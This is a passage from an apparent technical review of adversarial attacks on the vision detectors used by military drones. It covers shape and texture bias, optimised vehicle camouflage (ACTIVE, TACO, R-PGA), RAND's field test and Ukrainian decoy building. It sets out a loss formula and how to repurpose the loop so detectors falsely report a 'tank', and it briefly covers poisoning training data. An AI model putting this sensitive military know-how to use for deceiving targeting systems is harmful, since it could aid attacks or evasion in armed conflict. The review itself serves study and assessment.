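| People | 97 | 76 | 98 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 |
| Swin | 92 | 71 | 91 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture and nearly three quarters when the shuffling cut through the parts. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in preference for texture.

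The two losses aren't quite comparable, though, because the filter was milder than the shuffle. In the team's measurements, at nearly the same settings, the filter left about half of the fine detail, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the edge structure. A harsher filter might well have caused a loss of more than 20 per cent. The pictures were also easy to classify, since the team chose mostly those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence.

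In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both the cue-conflict images and the way the results are calculated. Many of the images are hard for anyone to recognise. When CNNs could choose any ImageNet category instead of only the experiment's 16, their answers matched the shape in only 4 per cent of cases on average and the texture in 21 per cent. Kim and colleagues therefore built a new set of 6,000 images, each with a single clear cue. People recognise ten of the categories by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. On these images, the CNNs' top-ranked answers were correct for 46 per cent of the shapes and 63 per cent of the textures. ResNet-50's texture preference score, where 0.5 means no preference, was 0.77 with the old images and 0.49 with the new ones.

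The 46 per cent is the best figure here for how well a classifier can do with shape alone, but it slightly overstates the value of shape. The team picked those categories because they are easy to recognise by shape, and its shape images keep distinctive structure inside the silhouette. A tank with its turret and gun might be as recognisable, but a covered truck, which is roughly a box on wheels, might not.

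These revisions weaken the idea that CNNs rely on texture, but they don't show that CNNs rely on the coarse outline instead. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83 per cent of its accuracy after the team cut each picture into nine squares and shuffled them, so it wasn't depending much on the outline of the whole object.

### Training and newer networks

How much a network uses shape depends heavily on how it is trained. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape share of 81 per cent instead of 22. Hermann and colleagues achieved much of the same increase with ordinary adjustments. They distorted the colours of the training pictures, added blur and noise, and avoided crops that showed only a fragment of the object. Together with longer training, these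 changes raised the shape share from 19.5 to 62.2 per cent and the raw rate of shape answers from 11.7 to 38.3 per cent. Accuracy on normal photographs fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent.

Video from a cheap drone is already blurred and noisy, so a detector trained on it may rely on shape more than an ImageNet classifier does, even if nobody intended that. This is an extrapolation from the result of Hermann and colleagues, who did not test such detectors.

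Vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and let every patch influence every other from the first layer, had a reputation for relying more on shape than CNNs do. In the table, the standard vision transformer (ViT) scores about the same as a CNN with modern training, so the training seems to account for much of the difference. CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions, comes closest to people. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reviews a comparison of 52 networks on the older cue-conflict test, in which CLIP relied on shape more than earlier networks did but was still much more texture-biased than people.

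This progress may not extend to the networks that a cheap drone can carry. MobileNetV3, a compact network with about a fifth of the parameters of ResNet-50, kept only 22 per cent of its accuracy after the finer shuffle, the worst result in the table. Developers often store a network's weights with fewer digits so that it can run on a small computer. Kim and colleagues found that the further they reduced the digits in ResNet classifiers, the less the networks responded to both shape and texture, and the weaker their preference for shape became.

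Vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture, are too large for such a computer, but an analyst on the ground could use one. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of these models on the cue-conflict images and found shape shares between 52.9 and 73.8 per cent when the models chose from a list. Changing only the wording of the question could move the share from 49 to 72 per cent. The same software could therefore give different answers about the same decoy depending on how its operator worded the question.

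*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment more relevant to range. It combined the coarse content of one picture with the fine detail of another and asked people and models which object was there. People named the coarse one in 79.5 per cent of their valid answers, while four recent models did so in 42 to 60 per cent. "Coarse" meant everything below 15 per cent of the highest spatial frequency in a picture 448 pixels wide, which is about as much detail as a picture 67 pixels wide can hold. A truck 300 metres from the example camera in the first section was 62 pixels long. At roughly that level of detail, people picked out the object more readily than the models did when the finer detail came from a different object. Coarse content includes blocks of light and colour as well as outlines, so the experiment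 doesn't isolate the effect of outline.

Newer networks differ in how well they take in the overall arrangement of a picture's parts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests this with 72 pairs of pictures. The two pictures in each pair are made of the same pieces, rearranged to show a different animal, so a network that registers only the pieces can't tell them apart.

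### A truck 18 pixels long

In most of these experiments the picture was about 224 pixels wide and the object took up much of it. The truck at 1 km was only 18 pixels long, so all of it would fit inside one square of Burgert and colleagues' finer grid, which had squares 37 pixels wide. At that size the distinction between local parts and overall outline largely disappears, because a network that responds only to short stretches of contour can take in the entire truck as one stretch.

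Experiments with BagNets support the same conclusion. A BagNet is a version of ResNet-50 that uses only small patches of the picture and doesn't relate distant patches to each other. With patches 33 pixels across, the right ImageNet category was among its top five guesses for 86.4 per cent of the photographs, against 92.9 per cent for the ordinary network. With nine-pixel patches, the figure was 70 per cent. Such a network can't use the outline of a cat that fills the frame, but a 33-pixel patch is nearly twice as long as the distant truck, so it could contain the truck's whole outline.

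The camera's resolution also limits which cues a network can use. At 1 km, where a pixel covers 38 centimetres, track links, netting and fine painted patterns blur into flat colour. The contrast between the vehicle and the field remains visible because it extends over several metres.

Distance also hides parts of the outline, and these tend to be the parts that best identify the vehicle. A tank's gun barrel is roughly 20 centimetres thick. At 300 metres it is about two pixels thick and easy to see. At 1 km it fills about half the width of a pixel, so its contrast with the ground drops by about half, and a little haze or video compression could make it invisible. Without a visible barrel, a tank differs from a truck mainly in its length, height and average colour, and perhaps in its shadow. A builder could match those with a tarpaulin over a frame if the decoy only had to be convincing at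 1 km.

A little experimental evidence suggests that an object's size affects whether a network relies on its outline or its texture. In the 2022 paper on signal strength, ResNet-50's preference for texture was linearly correlated with object size once the background was masked, which implies that smaller objects drew fewer texture answers. But the network was choosing between two cues that were both present, and it didn't have to find the object first.

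### Detectors on sketches, models and overhead images

Studies of detectors are scarcer and bear on outlines only indirectly. In *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 6,782 internet pictures of everyday objects in unusual forms, including line sketches, tattoos, cartoons and handmade models such as toys, origami and sculptures. They scored detectors by mean average precision (mAP), a measure from 0 to 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds, how many false reports it makes and how well it places its boxes. Faster R-CNN scored 37.4 on ordinary photographs, 9.8 on sketches, 10.1 on tattoos and 16.3 on handmade models.

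Sketches keep the contours but lose the colour and texture, so they offer roughly what a coarse-outline decoy would. The detector did about a quarter as well on them. It did slightly less than half as well on the handmade models, which are closer to actual decoys because they are solid objects in the wrong material. Artists also change proportions and poses, so material can't account for the whole drop.

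Mao and colleagues count it as a success when a detector labels a toy truck as a truck, but for a drone looking for military vehicles the same label would be a false alarm. A detector that does well on their benchmark copes with unfamiliar materials, which is useful in most jobs, but it may also be more likely to mistake a painted plywood decoy for a real vehicle. Scores on the benchmark have risen. Replacing the main feature-extracting network in Faster R-CNN with a newer one raised its score on handmade models from 16.3 to 24.0. Training Faster R-CNN on pictures repainted in other styles, much as Geirhos and colleagues had done with ImageNet, raised its average over all six kinds of unusual image from 16.4 to 20.4. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a new best result.

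Burgert and colleagues repeated their experiment on five collections of high-resolution aerial and satellite images. Smoothing the texture harmed recognition far more than it did with ordinary photographs, while shuffling harmed it less. This shows that the balance between the cues depends on the training images and the task. It isn't evidence of how a network recognises a vehicle from above, because many of the categories were things like fields and residential areas, which hardly have an outline.

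Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) came closest to a direct comparison on small vehicles in *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*. They placed computer-generated vehicles in overhead images at 12.5 centimetres per pixel, so a car 4.5 metres long was 36 pixels long. When they covered the vehicles with random blocks of five colours, the detectors lost a net 3 per cent of their detections in one rendering program and 20 per cent in a more realistic one. When they deformed the bodywork specifically to defeat the detectors, the losses were 90 and 79 per cent respectively.

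This comparison doesn't clearly favour shape, because the deformation was tuned and the random blocks weren't. A tuned colour pattern on an undeformed vehicle reduced the detectors' performance by 96 and 70 per cent, about as much as the tuned deformation. These detectors therefore tolerated an arbitrary repaint fairly well, but surface colour could still defeat them at 36 pixels. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues also measured only misses, so their results don't show how shape affects false alarms.

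### Sufficient, necessary, or more important at long range

The statement that detectors rely on outlines can mean three different things, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The experiments give only weak support to the idea that an outline is sufficient, so that a decoy with the right contour and nothing else will cause a false alarm. In the better tests, networks labelled filled shapes correctly about half the time, and VGG-19 needed five guesses to reach that rate. They almost never labelled bare contours correctly. Flat pictures with more interior detail do much better. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) distorted photographs of cars so that they would look upright and solid to an approaching driver, and laid them on the road in a driving simulator. Four detectors reported false vehicles at close range. Faster R-CNN did so in every frame from 9 metres, and RetinaNet in every frame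 only at 6 metres. The pixels that most influenced one of the detectors, YOLOv5, were at the wheels and the rear edge of the pictured car. A builder with a limited budget would therefore probably do better to add wheels and a dark gap under the hull than to perfect the roofline. None of these teams put a plain vehicle silhouette in a field and counted how often a drone's detector reported it, so the false-alarm rate of a pure outline is unknown.

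The evidence is against a general rule that a decoy with the wrong outline will fail. VGG-19 recognised a warplane from its rearranged pieces, and a classifier took the printed turtle for a rifle even though it kept a turtle's outline. However, the turtle's makers had the classifier's weights, and the warplane kept its wings and tail. Correct local shape seems nearly indispensable for a decoy built without access to the enemy's network, judging by how badly the jagged edges and the finer shuffle impaired recognition by the older and smaller networks.

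The third meaning is that an outline matters more as the number of pixels on target falls. This claim has the best support of the three, but mostly from optics. Fine texture disappears first, and a detector can't use detail the camera hasn't recorded. The evidence lacks an experiment that shrinks the same vehicle step by step and measures how much a detector depends on the outline at each size.

The rule must also fail at the lowest resolutions, where the outline is lost too. *An Investigation of Traffic Density Changes inside Wuhan during the COVID-19 Epidemic* (2020) counted vehicles in satellite images at 90 centimetres per pixel. A 7-metre truck would be about eight pixels long in them, close to the nine it covered at 2 km in the earlier example. The researchers write that vehicles at that resolution don't show enough shape to identify and are easily confused with other things. They used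 a map to restrict the search to roads, picked out spots brighter or darker than the road surface, discarded those of the wrong size or rough shape, and only then applied a neural network. Such a detector depends on where an object is as well as what it looks like, so a crude box on a road might deceive it more easily than a careful silhouette in a field.

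## Vehicle patterns and shapes optimised against detectors

The false stop signs and shop patches in the earlier experiments were flat. A vehicle is harder to design for because a drone may see its roof, sides and ends in changing light. Researchers have therefore begun to design the surface of a whole vehicle on a computer, and some have also altered its shape. The designs below are all meant to hide a real vehicle, but they are relevant to decoys because the same procedure could raise a detector's score instead of lowering it. The tests also show how well laboratory results hold up on a different detector or a physical object.

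### The optimisation loop

The overhead-vehicle study by Yeghiazaryan and colleagues used a typical procedure. The team started with 3D models of cars, each a mesh of about 1,000 points wrapped in a texture map, a flat image that holds the surface colours. A program placed one car at a time on a satellite image from which the team had removed the real vehicles, rotated the car at random and rendered the scene from overhead. Using only one car per image prevented the program from producing a pattern that works only when several painted cars stand together.

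The drawing software, or renderer, was differentiable, meaning it could also calculate how a small change to any part of the car would alter each pixel. Its pictures were too crisp, so the team blurred the cars. Detectors trained on moderately blurred cars did better on real aerial photographs than those trained on sharp or heavily blurred ones.

Three surrogate detectors, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5, then examined each picture. The team scored their output with the loss functions normally used for training, but entered an empty list as the correct answer:

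*L* = Σ *λ*ᵢ E[ *F*ᵢ(*D*ᵢ(*I*), ∅) ]

Here *I* is the rendered picture, *D*ᵢ(*I*) is the output of detector *i*, and ∅ is the empty list. *F*ᵢ is that detector's loss function, which penalises confident boxes when the target is the empty list. E is the average over many pictures, and *λ*ᵢ is a weight that stops one detector from dominating the sum. The program calculates how each colour on the car affects *L*, adjusts the colours to lower it, and draws a new batch of scenes. This method applies Expectation Over Transformation to a vehicle. One pass through the pictures took three hours on a single graphics card, and the team ran two or three passes.

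Finally, the team tested the finished cars on pictures the loop hadn't used. They placed 2,096 vehicles on aerial photographs using Blender, a more realistic renderer that can't supply the sensitivities the loop needs. For each design, they compared matching scenes with the original and altered cars. Suppose a detector finds 100 of the original cars. If it misses 60 of these once they are altered but finds five cars it had missed, the score is (60 − 5)/100, or 55 per cent.

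The Blender renders tested whether a design still works with a different renderer and background, but not whether it transfers to an unknown detector, because the same three detectors did the scoring. Those detectors were also trained on computer-drawn cars. On real aerial photographs, their average precision (AP), which is mAP for a single category, was only 49 to 64 per cent, while detectors trained on real photographs scored 80 to 96. The team built no physical copies.

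### Designs that someone could build

Without restrictions, the program produced finely detailed patterns in highly saturated colours that covered every surface, including the windows. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues estimate that printing such a pattern on vinyl wrap costs $2,000 or more, and a vehicle with covered windows cannot be driven. They therefore limited what the program could change and measured how much each limit reduced the pattern's effectiveness.

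The pattern had to be made of blocks about 15 centimetres across on the roof, which a crew could apply as stickers or painted squares. It could not cover the windows or other parts that must stay clear. In one version the program could choose only a few colours, and in another it could only arrange five colours taken from the background pictures.

To change the car's shape, the program moved the mesh's points along lines from the car's centre and kept the left and right sides symmetrical. The best balance between effect and distortion allowed movements of up to 40 per cent of the car's width, or 72 centimetres on a car 1.8 metres wide.

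The team then rated every design as good, neutral or bad for production cost, installation and everyday use, and added up the ratings. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, since nobody priced or fitted the designs. The table gives the ratings and the average scores.

| Design | Practicality | Renderer used for tuning | Blender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted pattern | −3 | 96% | 70% |
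| Coarse blocks | −1 | 95% | 64% |
| Windows left clear | −1 | 76% | 44% |
| Blocks, a few chosen colours, windows clear | +2 | 68% | 42% |
| Blocks, five fixed colours, windows clear | +3 | 13% | 45% |
| Random blocks, five fixed colours | not rated | 3% | 20% |
| Shape alone | −3 | 90% | 79% |
| Shape with blocks in five fixed colours | −2 | 89% | 78% |

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues conclude that practical designs deceive detectors less. In the renderer used for tuning, the most practical pattern scored 13 per cent and the unrestricted one 96. But some restrictions lowered the score much more than others. Using coarse blocks made almost no difference in the tuning renderer, probably because each image pixel covered 12.5 centimetres and the camera would have blurred anything much finer than a block. Keeping the windows clear lowered the score by 20 points in the tuning renderer and 26 in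 Blender.

The trade-off is much weaker in Blender. The three patterns that left the windows clear all scored between 42 and 45 per cent, although their practicality ratings ranged from −1 to +3. Tuning does not account for all of the cheapest pattern's 45 per cent, since random blocks in the same number of colours scored 20. The random blocks also covered the windows, so the 25-point gap may understate what tuning added.

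The paper's conclusion also ranks shape changes below patterns. That holds in the first renderer, but in Blender the deformed cars did better than the patterned ones. A deformation half as large, combined with blocks in five colours, did almost as well as the larger deformation alone.

### ACTIVE, TACO and R-PGA

Other teams have focused more on making patterns work across vehicles, detectors and views. *ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023) aimed for one pattern that would fit any vehicle. Because a texture map belongs to a particular model of car, the team projected a repeating pattern onto the car from three directions. They tuned it against YOLOv3 on five types of car in a driving simulator and tested it on five others. Their loss function lowered the score for every category, so that the detector wouldn't relabel the car as something else. Two further terms favoured smooth patterns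 and colours from the background.

Tests also showed that a pattern's effect can depend heavily on the renderer used to make it. An older design called FCA cut YOLOv3's AP for cars to 52 per cent in its own simple renderer, but in a realistic game engine the AP was 92 per cent, close to the 99.6 per cent for an unaltered car. With the ACTIVE pattern, the same change raised the AP from 1 to 7 per cent.

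Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2025), in *TACO*, applied the method to an American military truck, the M923, and to a newer detector, YOLOv8. They altered only the parts an army would normally paint, mainly the bodywork and tarpaulin, which make up about 80 per cent of the visible surface. They left the wheels, bumper and exhausts unchanged. To get the shadows right, they gave the renderer a second picture of each scene with the truck in plain grey. At locations not used in the loop, YOLOv8's AP fell from 73 to 1 per cent.

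*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the ready-made 3D model with a reconstruction from photographs. It represents an object as a cloud of small translucent blobs and separates each blob's own colour from the light falling on it. The team's previous version lacked this separation and could give the car a different pattern for each viewing direction, which paint cannot reproduce.

R-PGA also changes which views the program practises on. An average over all views can look good while the pattern keeps failing from a few of them. Lou and colleagues therefore kept a running difficulty score *s*ᵢ for each combination of angle, distance and lighting, based on how confidently the detector still found the car. The program drew combination *i* with a probability proportional to

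exp(*s*ᵢ/*τ*)

where *τ* controls how strongly it favours difficult views. The team set *τ* to 1, so a view with a score of 2 comes up about 2.7 times as often as one with a score of 1. Without this step, the average AP over six detectors was 9.7 per cent. With it, the figure was 6.8.

All three teams tested in simulation whether their patterns transferred to other detectors. The table gives AP before and after the new pattern was applied, both for the detector used in tuning and for the other detector that kept the highest AP. The teams used different vehicles and scenes, so these results can't be used to rank the three designs.

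| Design | Detector used for tuning | Most resistant other detector |
|---|---|---|
| ACTIVE | YOLOv3: 86% to 23% | PVT: 89% to 52% |
| TACO | YOLOv8: 73% to 1% | Faster R-CNN: 84% to 32% |
| R-PGA | YOLOv3: 53% to 2% | DINO: 90% to 74% |

R-PGA cut AP to between 2 and 6 per cent on four of the five conventional detectors it hadn't been tuned on, and to 25 per cent on the fifth, PVT. DINO and GLIP, which Lou and colleagues describe as vision foundation models, were far more resistant. GLIP's AP fell only from 94 to 67 per cent. If armies move to such models for analysis on the ground, a pattern tuned on YOLOv3 may have little effect there, even if it still fools a small detector aboard a drone.

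The headline figures in these studies may overstate the benefit of tuning. In Suryanto and colleagues' test, a random pattern cut the AP of one detector, Deformable DETR, from 84 to 48 per cent, and the tuned pattern cut it to 15. More than half of the drop therefore came from giving the car an odd surface. YOLOv7 was much less sensitive to random patterns. Its AP was 93 per cent for a normal car, 86 for a random pattern and 42 for the tuned one.

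AP can also fall much further than the number of detections. In Dimitriu and colleagues' test, the FCOS detector dropped from 64 to 24 per cent AP but still detected the truck in 55 per cent of the pictures, down from 75 per cent.

### Tests on model cars

Physical tests of these patterns are smaller than the simulations. Suryanto and colleagues 3D-printed two Tesla Model 3s at one-tenth scale and wrapped one in the ACTIVE pattern. YOLOv3's AP fell from 91 per cent for the plain car to 9 for the wrapped one. The pattern also transferred to other detectors, though less strongly, with AP at 26 per cent on two of them, 40 on YOLOX and 49 on YOLOv7. All four had scored above 80 on the plain car. The test had no model car with a random pattern, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from tuning the pattern.

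Lou and colleagues put printed stickers on a 1:24 scale model of an Audi Q5 and took about 1,200 photographs of each design. The R-PGA pattern reduced YOLOv3's AP from 91 per cent to an average of 28 per cent. It worked best in normal light, where AP was 18 per cent, and less well in strong light (30 per cent) and low light (36 per cent), even though the team had designed it to withstand changes in lighting. They ran the physical test only on YOLOv3, the detector they had tuned the pattern on, so it doesn't show whether the pattern would fool other detectors in the physical world.

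This trial also tested ACTIVE, a design three years older, on the same car. In simulation, R-PGA did much better, with an average AP of 7 per cent against ACTIVE's 24. When both patterns were applied to the toy car as stickers, the figures were 28 and 33, so R-PGA's lead shrank from 17 percentage points to 5. The photographs were taken from 20 to 50 centimetres away, which corresponds to 5 to 12 metres from a full-size car.

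### Vehicle type, orientation, position and range

The Dutch research organisation TNO has tested longer ranges, but with a digital attack. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf used recordings of seven Soviet-designed military vehicles, a pickup and an SUV. Each vehicle drove in a circle 100 metres across, which showed it from all sides and in changing positions, at distances from 1,000 to 4,500 metres. They trained YOLOv3 on the recordings, then used full access to its weights to compute a faint pattern to lay over the whole video frame. No pixel changed by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255, so an untrained viewer would be unlikely to notice.

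On daytime infrared video, a pattern trained only on vehicles at 1,500 metres cut the average mAP at the other distances from 0.55 to 0.07. The smallest reduction was 78 per cent, at 2,500 metres. Another pattern, trained on a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and the SUV, cut mAP for the other seven vehicles from 0.62 to 0.02. For the T-72 tank, mAP fell from 0.79 to zero. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, and a shuffled copy of the trained pattern reduced mAP by only 16 per cent.

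The attack was much weaker when the sensor changed. The pattern made for daytime infrared reduced mAP by 39 per cent on night-time infrared video and by 29 per cent on visible-light video. The visible-light pattern reduced it by 7 and 2 per cent on the two infrared sets. Van Lier and colleagues had trained a separate YOLOv3 for each type of video, so the weights changed along with the sensor and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects, though either would be discouraging for someone without the enemy's weights.

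The good results at long range don't apply to paint. The attacker inserts an overlay into the camera feed, so it stays the same size in pixels however far away the vehicle is, while paint looks smaller as the vehicle gets farther away. The finding about vehicle types is more useful to a designer. A weakness found using two types also affected the detection of seven others, which suggests that the detector relied on much the same features for all of them.

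### RAND's test with a Jeep

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, attached printed patches to a full-size Jeep Wrangler, laid others beside its route and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet (122 metres). They gave the attacker every advantage, including full knowledge of the three Faster R-CNN detectors. When they added the patches digitally, detection fell to nearly zero on all three detectors.

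The printed patches had much less effect. With the camera at a height of about 100 feet (30 metres), they could make a detector report the Jeep as two separate objects instead of drawing one correct box round it. Above that height the effect disappeared, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The detectors weren't ideal for the test, because none had a "Jeep" category and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without patches. All three still drew a box round it in most frames.

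Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks meant to hide objects are less of a risk to the US military than academic research implies. The side with the camera chooses the distance and angle, and a patch might have to be as large as a football field to work from far away. Even if a pattern works in 99 per cent of frames, a detector processing 30 frames a second will find a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, assuming independent errors. The detector's operators can also enlarge and shrink each picture before analysis, since few patterns work at every scale. Ordinary concealment is often cheaper and more effective than such patterns.

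The attacker's lack of information mattered less in a separate laboratory test. The RAND team trained a small classifier on pictures 32 pixels wide and attacked it with different amounts of knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 73 per cent to 8 when the attacker had the model, and to 18 when the attacker had to guess its design and training data. The attacks were digital, and the guess may have been unusually good because the attacker's substitute data came from a very uniform collection. Still, RAND's main objection is the difficulty of getting a pattern to register through a distant camera, more than the difficulty of learning which model is in use.

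Assuming the drone's lens covered 80 degrees, each pixel at 400 feet would span about 11 centimetres. That is close to the 12.5 centimetres per pixel in Yeghiazaryan and colleagues' later pictures, where patterns made of 15-centimetre blocks still scored 64 per cent in Blender. Their patterns covered the whole vehicle, and the loop had tuned them at that resolution. A football field is therefore probably not necessary at such heights, though the evidence comes from simulated cars.

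TACO and R-PGA don't answer this question because their simulated cameras were at most 35 and 20 metres away, respectively. With the example camera in the first section, the truck would be more than 500 pixels long at 35 metres, but 18 pixels long at 1 km.

RAND left decoys for future work, and its arguments apply to them to varying degrees. Distance blurs a tuned decoy just as it blurs a patch. The argument about the number of frames favours the decoy if the weapon acts on a single frame. The point about cheaper methods is harder to answer for tuned decoys, because the ordinary alternative, a plain copy, already looks right to a detector.

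### An umbrella that misleads a tracking drone

Most of these experiments fed images to a detector and counted the bounding boxes it produced, but a team at the University of California, Irvine, tested a printed pattern on complete flying drones. *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own* (Magill, 2026) describes the method, called FlyTrap. A person being followed by a drone opens an umbrella printed with a specially designed pattern. The drone's software responds as if the person were moving away, so the drone keeps flying closer until someone can catch it with a net or knock it down. The team reported success against three commercial models, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1.

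The result matters because the pattern worked through the drone's own camera, software and flight controls, and changed where the aircraft flew. However, Magill gives no success rates. The umbrella also deceived only the drone's tracking of a person it had already selected, and did not make it detect a target that wasn't there.

For decoys, the experiment qualifies a point from the first section. A surface tuned to raise a "tank" score has little effect once a pilot has chosen the target, but a surface tuned against the tracker may still work. Drawing an attack drone closer would be pointless because it is already approaching. A pattern that made the tracker switch from a real vehicle to a dummy beside it would be more useful. This is speculation, because the umbrella test showed only that a printed surface can steer a tracking drone.

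### Running the loop for false alarms

The vehicle studies above tried to make detectors miss vehicles, so what follows about decoys is mostly inference. The designer makes a small change to the program, replacing the empty list in the formula for *L* with a box labelled "tank" around the dummy. Lowering the loss then raises the "tank" score and improves the position of the box. Van Lier and colleagues cite digital attacks that make detectors report extra objects, so the principle works at least on image files.

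The TACO team produced false alarms by accident. An early version of their loss function ignored small boxes in the middle of the truck, because these overlapped too little with the box round the whole vehicle. The resulting pattern hid the truck but made YOLOv8 report parts of it as apples or suitcases. The team eliminated these false detections by including in the loss any box that lay mostly inside the truck. With some other patterns, YOLOv8 reported phantom objects on the ground nearby. An optimised surface can evidently cause false detections on a vehicle-sized object, but the ones reported here were in the wrong category, and those on the truck were too small to pass for a vehicle.

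A decoy has less to gain from tuning than camouflage does. YOLOv8 found the simulated M923 truck in plain paint in 75 per cent of pictures, and Faster R-CNN found it in 87 per cent. A perfect untuned copy would be detected equally often, so tuning could add at most 25 and 13 percentage points. An ordinary military camouflage pattern, included for comparison, raised the detection rate on five of the six detectors, including YOLOv8, where the rate reached 82 per cent. On Faster R-CNN the rate fell to 82 per cent. Standard army paint may therefore make a dummy truck more convincing to some detectors without any optimisation, but this was one pattern on one simulated truck, and Dimitriu and colleagues didn't investigate the reason.

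Optimising a pattern should help more at long range, where detectors miss many real vehicles too, but the camera also records less of the pattern there. At 1 km, the designer of a dummy truck has only about 18 by 8 patches of colour to work with on each side. A program could still arrange those, and someone could easily test in simulation whether its arrangement would work better than a blurred copy of a real truck.

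The practicality ratings would also change for a dummy. Nobody has to drive it, so the designer can cover the windows. Keeping them clear lowered the score of Yeghiazaryan and colleagues' otherwise unrestricted pattern by at least 20 points in both renderers. Deforming a real car's bodywork is very expensive, but a dummy's frame has to be built anyway, and an unusual frame need not cost much more than an accurate one. The designer is still limited by how far the dummy can depart from a real vehicle before a person notices.

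Which viewing angles matter most also depends on whether the pattern is meant to hide a vehicle or make a decoy convincing. R-PGA concentrates on the angles from which the detector still detects the car, because a single detection can reveal a real vehicle. A decoy's designer can ignore the worst angles and optimise for the directions from which drones usually approach, unless the software requires several detections in a row.

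Zhang and colleagues point out that decoys which fool a detector give the defender examples to train on, whereas a pattern that successfully hides a vehicle leaves nothing to notice. They also consider it easy to update a model against a particular pattern once someone has spotted it. Optimising the decoys' surface could therefore become a disadvantage. If every decoy in a batch has the same optimised surface and real vehicles don't, a retrained detector can learn to use that surface to tell them apart.

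## Ukrainian decoys and the reported work to test them against neural networks

In 2023, Serhii Tsybulia of the National Defence University of Ukraine and Artem Volokyta of Kyiv Polytechnic proposed applying the technique behind the printed turtle to decoys. Their paper, *Ways to Mask Military Objects from Detection by Artificial Intelligence Systems*, is for army engineers who hide real equipment and set out imitations. It reviews existing research and contains no new experiments.

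### What a designer can change in wartime

Tsybulia and Volokyta first consider attacks on a model before it goes into service. An attacker could add malicious examples to its training data. Pictures of military equipment take a long time to collect, so developers may download free sets that nobody has checked. Tsybulia and Volokyta cite a medical study in which adding 8 per cent of malicious data to a training set changed the recommended drug doses by 75 per cent. An attacker could also tamper with a public network, and developers who later adapt it by replacing its last layers would keep the flaws in the rest. They argue that attacks on the model itself are the most effective kind, but are rare because the attacker needs to know the algorithm or have access to the training data.

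The more practical option is evasion, which means changing what a trained model sees. A laboratory researcher can do this by editing an image file. In war, a decoy designer can't edit the images from enemy drones, satellites or missile seekers, and usually doesn't know which model processes them. He must judge success from indirect signs, such as what the enemy does next. Tsybulia and Volokyta conclude that only physical attacks are possible. They include jamming or shelling the reconnaissance system among these, but consider special coatings and materials the most accessible method for engineers.

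This argument establishes what the designer can change, but not how to choose the change. The designer can still tune a surface on a surrogate detector. According to the paper, likely candidates include YOLO, SSD and Mask R-CNN, which developers often use because building a model from scratch takes time and expertise.

The proposal about decoys is only a few sentences long. Imitating military objects is one of the tasks of camouflage troops, who use both flat and solid mock-ups. Tsybulia and Volokyta cite the printed turtle and conclude that adversarial attacks can be used to imitate three-dimensional objects. That is a reasonable idea to test, but the turtle is weak evidence for it because its makers had the classifier's weights. Tsybulia and Volokyta write that a wartime designer will usually not have them.

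Nearly all the other evidence in the review concerns hiding. In one cited study, stickers on a Toyota Camry caused a detector to miss it. Another tested printed patterns on the ground around aircraft against 16 models, some of which stopped finding the aircraft altogether. A coating of aerogel, a very light insulating material, reduced YOLOv3's performance by 64.6 per cent, but the cited experiment was about clothing that hides people from infrared cameras. The review lists three outcomes that count as a successful attack, all of which would be failures for a decoy: the detector doesn't propose the object's location, it gives the object a wrong category or too low a score, or it finds the object without classifying it clearly.

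Tsybulia and Volokyta also warn that adversarial patches are mosaics that look unnatural to a human observer, which draws attention to something that should stay hidden. A decoy is supposed to draw attention, but a decoy howitzer covered in coloured squares may not look like a howitzer to the pilot inspecting it.

### How the makers choose shape and materials

Ukrainian workshops had been building decoys for over a year by then, and press accounts of their methods don't mention neural networks. Metinvest's *Ukraine's Armed Forces Employ Decoys to Locate the Source of Russian Artillery* (2023), adapted from a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes how the steel company's staff started by printing pictures of weapons from the internet and working out how to reproduce them in light materials. They then made plywood stencils for cutting the parts out of rigid foam, so that every copy would be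 the same. A decoy of the Soviet-designed D-20 howitzer takes four days to build, an American M777 howitzer two weeks and a large 35D6 radar a month. For a decoy mortar, they mount a length of sewage pipe on an old satellite dish.

Decoy makers choose materials by balancing cost, weight and what different sensors pick up. Plywood is cheap but has the wrong heat signature, so the workshop adds metal, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of a CNN report, *Ukrainian Armed Forces' equipment allegedly destroyed by Russians* (2023). Workers set off agricultural smoke bombs inside the decoy's barrel to imitate one that has just fired. The decoy must also be easy to move. Kyiv Post reports that troops can put together Metinvest's flat-packed M777 in less than half an hour. Two people can assemble the volunteer group Na Chasi's version in three minutes without tools, according to Shevchenko's BBC report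 *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns*.

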